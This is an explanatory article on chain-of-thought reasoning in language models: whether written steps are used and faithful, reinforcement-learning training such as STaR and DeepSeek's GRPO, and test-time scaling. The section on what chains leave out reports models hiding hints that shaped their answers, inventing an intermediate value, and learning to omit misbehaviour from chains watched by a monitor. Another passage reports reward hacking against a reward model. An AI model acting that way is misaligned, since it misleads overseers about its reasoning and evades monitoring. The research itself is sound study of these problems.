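Multiplication is a good example of written steps improving sample efficiency. A model can in principle multiply in one forward pass, and problems are easy to generate in any quantity, yet models still do far better with written steps. Locality explains little here, because the training data can put each problem right next to its answer.

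Easier learning can't replace serial depth altogether. In Li and colleagues' experiment, hints during training helped only a little on serial tasks.

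## Do models use the steps they write?

A model could write out steps without using them to reach its answer. Every explanation of why chains of thought help depends on the model using the steps, at least on problems where accuracy improves. Researchers test this by altering the chains and checking whether the answers change.

Researchers also ask whether chains are faithful, meaning that they reflect what determined the answer. This is a stricter requirement than the model needing the steps to reach its answer. A student may need written arithmetic to finish an exam question and still not mention copying the method from a neighbor. The arithmetic is then only a partial account of where the answer came from.

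### Cutting chains short and adding mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant model eight multiple-choice tests and collected 100 chains of thought for each question, most of them three to six sentences long.

In one experiment, researchers cut the chains short at various points and had the model answer immediately. If the answer matched the one from the full chain, the missing sentences had made no difference to it. In another, a second model introduced a mistake into one sentence, and the first model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a TV and 24% of those people owned at least four. The first model had originally multiplied the two and got 7.2%. When the second model changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the first model got 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and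 chose 4.67%.

The table shows six of the eight tests. The last two columns show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the different positions of the cut or mistake.

| Test | Correct without a chain | Correct with a chain | Answer changed by a cut | Answer changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
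| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 7% | 15% |
| ARC Easy (grade-school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model relied on its steps most in algebra, where they also raised accuracy most. On the easiest science questions, it nearly always gave the same answer with or without them, so the steps mostly explained an answer the model had already reached.

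The steps a model relies on don't always help. On LogiQA, the chains of thought changed many answers but barely improved the score, and on HellaSwag they lowered it.

Lanham and colleagues also tested two ways a chain might help regardless of what it visibly says. Replacing the chain with filler gave no improvement, as in Wei's experiment with dots, so the extra forward passes weren't enough by themselves. To test whether the choice of words carried hidden information, they had another model reword the beginning of each chain without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost every test.

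### Easy questions and hard ones

The same question can be hard for one model and easy for another. On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a chain of thought more often than the model with 175 billion did. Lanham and colleagues also tested addition problems, where they could control the difficulty, and found that the answer was more likely to be the same with and without written steps when the model was larger or the sum was easier.

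"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" concluded that larger models often produce less faithful reasoning, because removing the chain changed their answers less often. But the paper acknowledged that a chain can describe a model's reasoning correctly even when the model doesn't need it. The result is better evidence that stronger models can answer more questions without writing out steps first.

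Reasoning models show a similar split. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probes could identify the answer from the start of the chain, well before a reader of the text could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of much harder science questions, the probes were far less accurate at first and improved gradually as the model wrote, so the model seems to have worked out those answers along the way.

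### Copying the last line

Many worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". A model that reads a finished solution can copy that line without following the steps, which makes some experiments misleading. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, solutions to GSM8K problems with errors inserted at different points. Errors in the last third lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points, while earlier errors did not lower it. The answer line seems to explain most of that drop, because when Garcia removed only that line, errors in the last third lowered accuracy by 4 points.

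Garcia then combined correct and incorrect steps with correct and incorrect answer lines. The table shows how often the same model gave the right answer.

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong steps | 95% | 2% |

The answer line affected the models' answers far more than the steps did. The biggest model Garcia tested, which has 32 billion parameters, relied less on the answer line. It gave the right answer 94% of the time when correct steps ended in a wrong answer line.

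These experiments show how models read finished solutions, which can differ from how they write their own. Garcia checked models as they wrote and found that they had settled on an answer early in under 5% of cases. Earlier steps also mattered when the solution never stated its answer. Errors in the first third of such solutions reduced the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, another small model, from 80% to 3%.

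Lanham's experiment with inserted mistakes largely avoids this problem, because the model wrote the rest of the chain itself and had no correct answer line left to copy.

### Which sentences matter

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked for the most influential sentences in long chains. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten competition math problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one chain that led to the right answer and one that led to a wrong one. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

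For each sentence S, they had the model finish the solution 100 times with S in place and 100 times from just before it, so that the model could write something else. They then compared the answers:

importance of S = D[ p(answer | a different sentence instead of S), p(answer | S) ]

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero if they are identical. The researchers counted only replacements that differed in meaning from S, since a paraphrase would reveal little.

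Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered earlier work had the most influence, and calculations had less. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. This is wrong, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The chance of a correct final answer rose sharply at the 13th sentence, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. That sentence contained no result, but it led to 419,430 and then to the correct answer, 19.

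Cutting the chain short would not have shown this, because a model forced to answer right after the 13th sentence would not have done the conversion yet and would still get the problem wrong. When Bogdan and colleagues forced early answers, calculations appeared to matter most. But once the model has chosen a method, it will probably do the necessary calculations anyway, so replacing one of them changes little.

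A chain therefore seems to record both intermediate results and decisions about what to compute next, and the model can revise those decisions. The evidence comes mainly from 20 chains by one model, on problems the researchers chose because the outcome was uncertain.

### Bad examples and sound reasoning

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) measured how much worked examples help when their reasoning is invalid. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. A valid solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

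The researchers rewrote all the examples this way and tested text-davinci-002, the GPT-3 version that Kojima's group used, on 800 GSM8K problems. They also tried valid examples with the parts in the wrong order, and examples whose working was unrelated to their questions.

| Examples in the prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4% |
| Valid steps | 48.5% |
| Invalid steps | 39.5% |
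| Steps in scrambled order | 23.1% |
| Steps unrelated to the question | 11.0% |

Examples with invalid reasoning gave nearly three quarters of the improvement that valid ones did. But when the model reached a correct answer after seeing invalid examples, its own steps were almost always sound, so this result does not mean that the model's own reasoning could be invalid too.

The examples mainly show the model what kind of answer to write, one that starts from the facts in the question and proceeds in order. This fits the imitation explanation, since an example about Leah's chocolates contains no numbers that the model needs for a new question. The steps that the model writes for the new question do contain such numbers, so a mistake in one of them can make the final answer wrong.

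Order also matters in training. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that shuffling the steps in long worked solutions before training a model on them did far more harm than changing details within the steps. The model trained on shuffled steps still wrote long answers full of words typical of reasoning, but its accuracy fell sharply. In other work, however, models trained on random or corrupted steps did about as well as those trained on correct ones.

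### Content or length

If models use the content of their steps, adding words without adding reasoning shouldn't help much. This is hard to test by comparing long and short chains, because models tend to write more on problems they are likely to get wrong, which makes long chains look harmful.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, got around this by having each of 25 models answer the same questions many times. They paired short and long answers that followed the same plan, the long one at least 1.5 times the length of the short one. Another model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden so the results couldn't sway it.

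On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the longer answers from 13 reasoning models were 0.5 percentage points less accurate on average, which is practically no difference. Longer answers were 1.9 points more accurate for a group of models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger model R1. Models without reasoning training showed no clear gain from longer answers on MATH-500, though some did on the easier GSM8K problems.

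Wang and Reid then looked at what the extra text contained. Checking a result made a difference to whether the longer answer was the better one, most clearly in the DeepSeek group, but restating or elaborating on a point did not.

They also rewrote solutions to be shorter or longer and had models answer from them. Fuller explanations of the same steps typically raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points. In a related experiment with six models, padding a concise solution to about 119 words with fluent text that contained no reasoning left accuracy about the same. A solution of about 139 words that explained the steps more fully beat the padded one by 2 to 25 points, depending on the model.

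These results count against the idea that extra forward passes help by themselves, and they fit the serial depth explanation. They don't show that long chains are useless, because Wang and Reid kept the plan fixed, whereas a model can also use extra tokens to try a second method or find a mistake.

### What chains leave out

A model can use its chain and still omit something important from it. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with hints. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the chains justified the wrong answers without ever mentioning the pattern.

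In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues put a suggested answer in the prompt. Models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

The percentages depend heavily on the method. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a higher acknowledgment rate for DeepSeek-R1, 74.8%, probably because it used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The model may also have changed between the two experiments. In both, a substantial share of the chains still did not mention the hint.

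Another experiment that Barez and colleagues describe goes against Habryka's prediction that chains would become less faithful. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no comparable training in reasoning. But when developers also reward a model for chains that look harmless to a monitor, it can learn to leave its misbehavior out of the chain, so the effect of training on faithfulness depends on what developers reward.

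Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain can leave out a hint and still affect the answer. To measure this, they mixed and matched questions and chains. Let p(q, c) be the probability that a model gives the hinted answer after reading question q and chain c. Let q′ be the question with the hint, and c′ a chain that the model wrote after seeing the hint but that doesn't mention it. Then

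direct effect of the hint = p(q′, c) − p(q, c)

effect through the chain = p(q, c′) − p(q, c)

The second line removes the hint from the question and keeps only the chain that the hint influenced. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, these chains still made the hinted answer more likely for all three small models on all three tests. Results for a larger reasoning model were mixed, and with one kind of hint the chains made the hinted answer less likely.

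A chain of thought can help produce an answer while hiding the reason for it. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It worked backward from the hint and made up an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead to 4.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) shows the same gap more directly. The researchers inserted thoughts into models' reasoning, such as an intention to avoid mentioning Lincoln. With the most extreme kind of inserted thought, the share of DeepSeek-R1's responses that gave the answer it was supposed to avoid fell from 99.7% to 26.4%. The model disclosed the thought in only 5.1% of cases.

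### Is a chain an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that nobody should treat a chain as an explanation without further checks. They say that a faithful explanation must include every important cause of the answer, and that chains often leave some out. They add that a network does many things in parallel, while a chain describes one sequence of steps. They classified 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning as relying on chains to reveal a model's internal computation.

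Barez and colleagues also discuss other researchers' reply that on hard problems the model needs its written steps to reach the answer. In those cases the chain is part of the computation, even if it doesn't fully describe it. Barez and colleagues accept that this can happen but want researchers to check it for each task.

Written steps can make a model's answers more accurate if they contain results or decisions that the model uses later, whether or not they explain how it got them. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by recalling roughly what two numbers of that size add up to. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying digits. That description was wrong, but the answer of 95 was correct, so a later step could still use it.

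## How did reinforcement learning improve written reasoning?

A prompt can get a model to write out steps, but it doesn't make the model better at them. Training can, though at first that meant paying people to write thousands of solutions for the model to copy. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so training needs only questions and a way to check the answers.

### Learning from its own successes

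Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, published a simple version two months after Wei's paper first appeared. They used GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters, and repeated four steps:

1. Prompt the model with about ten worked examples and have it write a solution to every question in a large collection.
2. Discard the solutions that end in a wrong answer.
3. Fine-tune the original model on the rest.
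4. Start again, with the newly trained model writing the solutions.

A question that the model never solves contributes nothing to this loop, so for those questions Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint and asked for a solution that led to it. They removed the hint before training. One round with hints raised accuracy on two-digit addition from under 1% to 32%.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, and on GSM8K.

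| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, this nearly matched a version of GPT-3 that was 30 times larger and fine-tuned on answers, which scored 73.0%.

The method works only if the model can already get some answers right. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, was too weak for it to work even on arithmetic. A model can also reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, especially on multiple-choice questions, where a random guess is right a fifth of the time. When the researchers sampled more randomly to collect more correct answers, more of those answers came from faulty steps, and the steps the model wrote for addition problems became nonsense.

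STaR is close to a standard method in reinforcement learning called the policy gradient. To raise the average reward, training changes the parameters in the direction

average of [reward × gradient of log P(solution)]

where the gradient is the change in parameters that most increases the solution's log probability. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, wrong solutions drop out of the average, just as STaR discards them.

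### o1 and R1-Zero

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two graphs showing that the model's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more thinking time, but it left the amounts of computing power off the axes. The Chinese company DeepSeek was much more open about its method in *DeepSeek-R1*, which appeared in January 2025 and later in *Nature*.

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. It trained this model with reinforcement learning, without first showing it any solutions to copy, and called the result R1-Zero. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning before its answer, but gave it no advice about how to reason. A program checked math answers against known answers and ran the model's code on test cases. The model got one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning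 and answer in the right places, but none for the quality of its reasoning steps.

### Group relative policy optimization

DeepSeek's training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each answer against other answers to the same question. For R1-Zero, the model wrote 16 answers to every question. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

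Suppose a group has four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73, and the others get −0.58. Training makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely. If only one answer in 16 is right, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare.

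Unlike basic STaR, GRPO also uses wrong answers, but only when the group contains a right one. If all 16 attempts at a question fail, every score equals the group average and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but the chance falls to 15% if it solves the problem only 1% of the time.

The full objective also limits how much the model changes. Let ρ be an answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Training maximizes the average of

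min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D

The clip function keeps ρ within a set range, so once a good answer has become sufficiently more likely, making it even more likely doesn't increase the objective. D is the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

The older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually needs a second network, about as large as the first, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. This prediction is difficult for long chains of thought, because a model may later revise what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In DeepSeek's tests, PPO did nearly as well after careful tuning, but it needed more computation.

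### What happened during training

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 512 answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Voting over several answers raised the final figure to 86.7%. The model quickly learned to solve the easier problems in the MATH collection, while its accuracy on the hardest ones rose from about 55% to 90% over the whole run.

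The model's responses also grew steadily to thousands of tokens, although the reward did not depend on length. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped, presumably because some earlier responses had been cut off at the old limit.

During R1-Zero's training, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, then surged after step 8,000. DeepSeek calls this an "aha moment" and presents it as evidence that the model developed its own way of reasoning. But the surge came at about the time DeepSeek raised the length limit, so the higher limit may explain some of it. DeepSeek also acknowledges that the base model's training text included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may not have developed all of its reasoning on its own.

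The reinforcement learning took about 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek valued at $202,000. That is very little for a model of this size, but it doesn't include pretraining.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek made the released model, R1, by first fine-tuning the base model on thousands of readable chains of thought. It then alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. The model scored only 59.0% on AIME after the first round of fine-tuning, but 79.8% after the later stages.

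### Why mathematics and programming gained most

The table compares R1-Zero and R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary assistant that DeepSeek made from the same base model.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
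| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero did far better than V3 at competition mathematics and far worse at open-ended requests. Its training rewarded correct answers but not good writing. R1's high score on open-ended requests came mainly from later training stages, which added general examples and a reward model (a second network trained to judge which of two responses is better).

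A language model trained with a reward model can learn to produce responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly. In one DeepSeek experiment, the reward kept rising while the language model's performance in programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used reward models only in the last 400 steps of R1's training. A verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check such as running a unit test or comparing the response with a known answer, is much harder to exploit, so training can continue for thousands of steps.

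Some work in mathematics and programming is hard to check. DeepSeek left out proofs because it had no reliable way to grade them automatically. Software repairs have tests, but these take a long time to run, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on repairs. This probably explains why R1 scored only seven points higher than V3 on SWE-bench Verified.

The base model also has to succeed occasionally, or reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. DeepSeek says that V3-Base was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, and that this is why it could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

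Training on mathematics doesn't reliably improve performance on other tasks. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 12 billion on the same 48,000 math problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

### Checking and backtracking

Base models also differ in how much they learn from the same training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown. In this game, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and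 Llama about 30%.

The researchers looked for four habits in the models' solutions: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backward from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama even before reinforcement learning. The training can strengthen a habit only if the habit sometimes appears in successful attempts, so it had less to strengthen in Llama.

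To test this explanation, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on example solutions that contained the habits. Llama then matched or beat Qwen. Surprisingly, it did just as well when all the solutions were wrong. Fine-tuning on placeholder text of the same length left it at about 30% to 35%, so extra tokens alone weren't enough. Llama also caught up when the researchers continued its pretraining on mathematical web pages chosen because they contained the habits.

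When Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two. This may be specific to Countdown, where trying many combinations works well. Late in its training, Qwen also stopped commenting on its failed attempts and just tried one combination after another. Counting words such as "wait" is therefore an unreliable measure of how much a model checks its work.

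A model that checks its work and backtracks can recover from more of its mistakes, which helps explain why Dziri and colleagues were too pessimistic about long chains.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether the trained models could solve any problems that their base models could not. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, then for that problem

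pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on one but lowers it to zero on the other.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | Almost 100% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on the first try, yet it can solve only half as many problems.

Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

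The base model's correct answers don't seem to be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it rarely got right, and for 24 of them they found at least one solution with sound reasoning. The base models also assigned high probabilities to solutions written by the trained models. The researchers concluded that the reinforcement learning they studied made existing solutions more likely without adding new kinds of reasoning. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, did let a model solve more problems than its base model could.

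Other researchers disagree. Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that much longer training let models solve a wider range of problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can also extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

In the 2025 paper *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues found that a Qwen math model improved a lot even when they rewarded its answers at random, while Llama models gained little. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the Qwen model must have been using abilities it already had. This supports Yue's view, but it also suggests that Qwen models are unusual, which makes the evidence harder to interpret because most of Yue's experiments used them.

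By October 2026 it was clear that reinforcement learning can either lower or raise pass@1024. Cheng and colleagues most often found higher pass@1 and lower pass@1024, as Yue would predict. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base Qwen model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on one programming test.

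Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods that the Qwen model used on 240 questions before and after training. It used fewer methods per question afterward, an average of 2.66 instead of 3.24. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method missing from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 base attempts compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a faster search. Some of these methods were probably just rare before training, since a method that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

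Training can also increase the number of problems a model solves in practice by making its existing methods more likely. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, pass@1024 rises from about 10% to almost 100%. The effect is larger for long solutions. If a solution has 100 steps and each has a 90% chance of being right, a complete solution appears about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it appears in 37% of attempts. Each step was already likely before training, but the complete solution would have been too rare to see.

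The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a new ability. Someone who needs the right answer on the first try benefits either way, because one correct solution among 256 is of little use without a way to recognize it. These experiments also used fairly small models and short training. Cheng's main runs lasted 200 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, so they can't establish what the largest training runs do.

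### What more training buys

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as training compute C increases:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the starting accuracy, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. Suppose accuracy starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60% and B is 1. At C_mid the model reaches 40%. Ten times that compute brings it to 56%, and another tenfold increase adds only 3 points.

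A curve like this could let a company predict the result of a long training run from its early stages. Cheng and colleagues tested this by fitting curves to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continuing the runs to step 350. An S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the early results almost equally well. After step 200, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that included programming leveled off. Predictions were good for mathematics but less reliable for programming and planning.

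In late 2025, Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning needs much more compute than longer thinking to produce the same gain in accuracy. He estimated from o1's graphs that 100 times more thinking raised its AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, training would need 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more thinking. A later graph covering the training of o1 and o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, fits this estimate. It shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold.

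These gains were cheap at first because companies used little reinforcement learning. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only about 9% to the total. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps before further increases became too expensive. He also argued that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from making longer chains of thought useful, which companies pay for every time someone uses the model.

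Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* similarly predicted that tenfold increases every few months could not last much more than a year, after which growth would slow to about fourfold a year. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, points out that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. Ord's main estimate comes from one company's results on one mathematics competition.

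Progress has not slowed as Ord's argument might suggest. A year later, METR's time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. His estimate could still be right, because it covers only the effect of adding compute to reinforcement learning, and models can also improve through better training methods and pretraining. Gains from pretraining, which Ord thought had stalled, sped up in 2026 according to OpenAI's figures. Better pretraining also helps reinforcement learning, because a base model that already solves more problems gives the training more successes to reward.

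## How does accuracy grow with more thinking, and where does it stop?

A trained reasoning model can use more test-time compute by writing a longer chain of thought, or by writing many separate chains from which a vote or a verifier selects one answer. These methods all tend to raise accuracy at first, but stop helping for different reasons.

### Longer chains, votes and verifiers

A longer chain adds serial depth and gives the model a chance to fix mistakes. Sampling separate chains gives it more tries but no more depth, because each chain starts from the question alone.

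Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, or voting, in 2022 and used 40 chains to get PaLM's 74% on GSM8K. Voting works because wrong chains tend to reach different answers. If 40% of chains reach the right answer and the rest are split among several wrong ones, the right answer usually wins the vote even though most chains are wrong.

A verifier scores each attempt, and the software keeps the highest-scoring one. The verifier can be a second model, like the one Cobbe's group used on GSM8K, or a program such as a set of unit tests.

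| Method | What it needs | When it stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| One longer chain | A model that can make use of extra steps | The model has run out of useful steps, or replaces a right answer with a wrong one |
| Separate chains and a vote | Short answers that a program can compare | The most common answer is wrong |
| Separate chains and a verifier | A reliable way to tell right from wrong | The verifier prefers a wrong answer, or every attempt is wrong |

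The better method depends on whether the user is short of money or time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, compared one long chain with a vote over shorter ones, using a 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. The long chain needed fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy, but voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster because its chains can run in parallel.

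### Why averages improve slowly

If a model has probability p of solving a single problem on each try, the chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially as k grows. At p = 2%, the chance that a hundred tries all fail is 13%, so pass@100, the chance that at least one succeeds, is 87%. Another hundred tries multiply the failure rate by 0.13, reducing it to about 2%.

Averages over many problems fall much more slowly, often as a power law, in which multiplying the number of tries by ten always divides the failure rate by the same factor. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both can be true. (Schaeffer also made the argument that emergent abilities may be a mirage.) Suppose a test has problems of every difficulty, with p spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then

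average failure after k tries = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1 / (k + 1)

| Tries | Failure when p = 50% | Failure when p = 2% | Average failure when p is spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 98% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 82% | 9% |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 13% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.1% |

After 100 tries, the model has solved nearly all the problems with a high p, its chance of solving a given problem in one try. The remaining failures come mostly from problems where p is around 1% or lower, which make up about 1% of the total. After 1,000 tries, they come mostly from problems where p is around 0.1%. However many tries the model gets, some harder problems remain, and their share of the total determines the average failure rate.

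Real tests often contain more hard problems than an even spread would. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that average failure after k tries falls in proportion to k⁻ᵇ when the number of problems with a success rate p near 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹, and that under mild conditions no other distribution gives that law. Ten times as many tries cuts failure to a tenth with an even spread, where b is 1, but only halves it when b is 0.3.

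In a test of Pythia, a family of small public models, on 128 problems from MATH, each problem's failure rate fell exponentially with more attempts, while the average followed a power law. This explanation also makes it possible to predict the result of a far larger run from a modest number of samples, by estimating how the chance of success on a single attempt varies across problems. On artificial data, this took between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to fit the curve directly.

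### Up to 10,000 tries

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) reported the power law in *Large Language Monkeys*. They measured coverage, another name for pass@k. Most of their experiments used 10,000 attempts per problem.

| Model and test | Coverage with one attempt | Coverage with many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on SWE-bench Lite (software repairs) | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
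| Gemma-2B on CodeContests (programming contests) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M on MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |

The best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite at the time, which combined two stronger models, scored 43%. Repeated attempts could also be cheap. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per problem with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

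Within a family of models, the coverage curves had nearly the same shape. Bigger models started with higher coverage, but raising coverage from one given level to another took about the same multiple of attempts at every size. But all eight Pythia models scored zero on CodeContests even after 10,000 attempts, possibly because their training data contained little code.

These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability. Pythia-160M is tiny, and Brown and colleagues counted a MATH problem as solved if the final answer matched. Many of those answers are small whole numbers, so 10,000 attempts probably included many lucky guesses. Larger models did better. The researchers read 105 chains in which Llama-3-8B had reached the listed answer to a GSM8K problem, and the reasoning was sound in more than 90% of them. The 56% on software repairs also depends on using the benchmark's own tests to pick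 out the successful attempt, and a developer with a new bug may not have such tests yet.

### The verification gap

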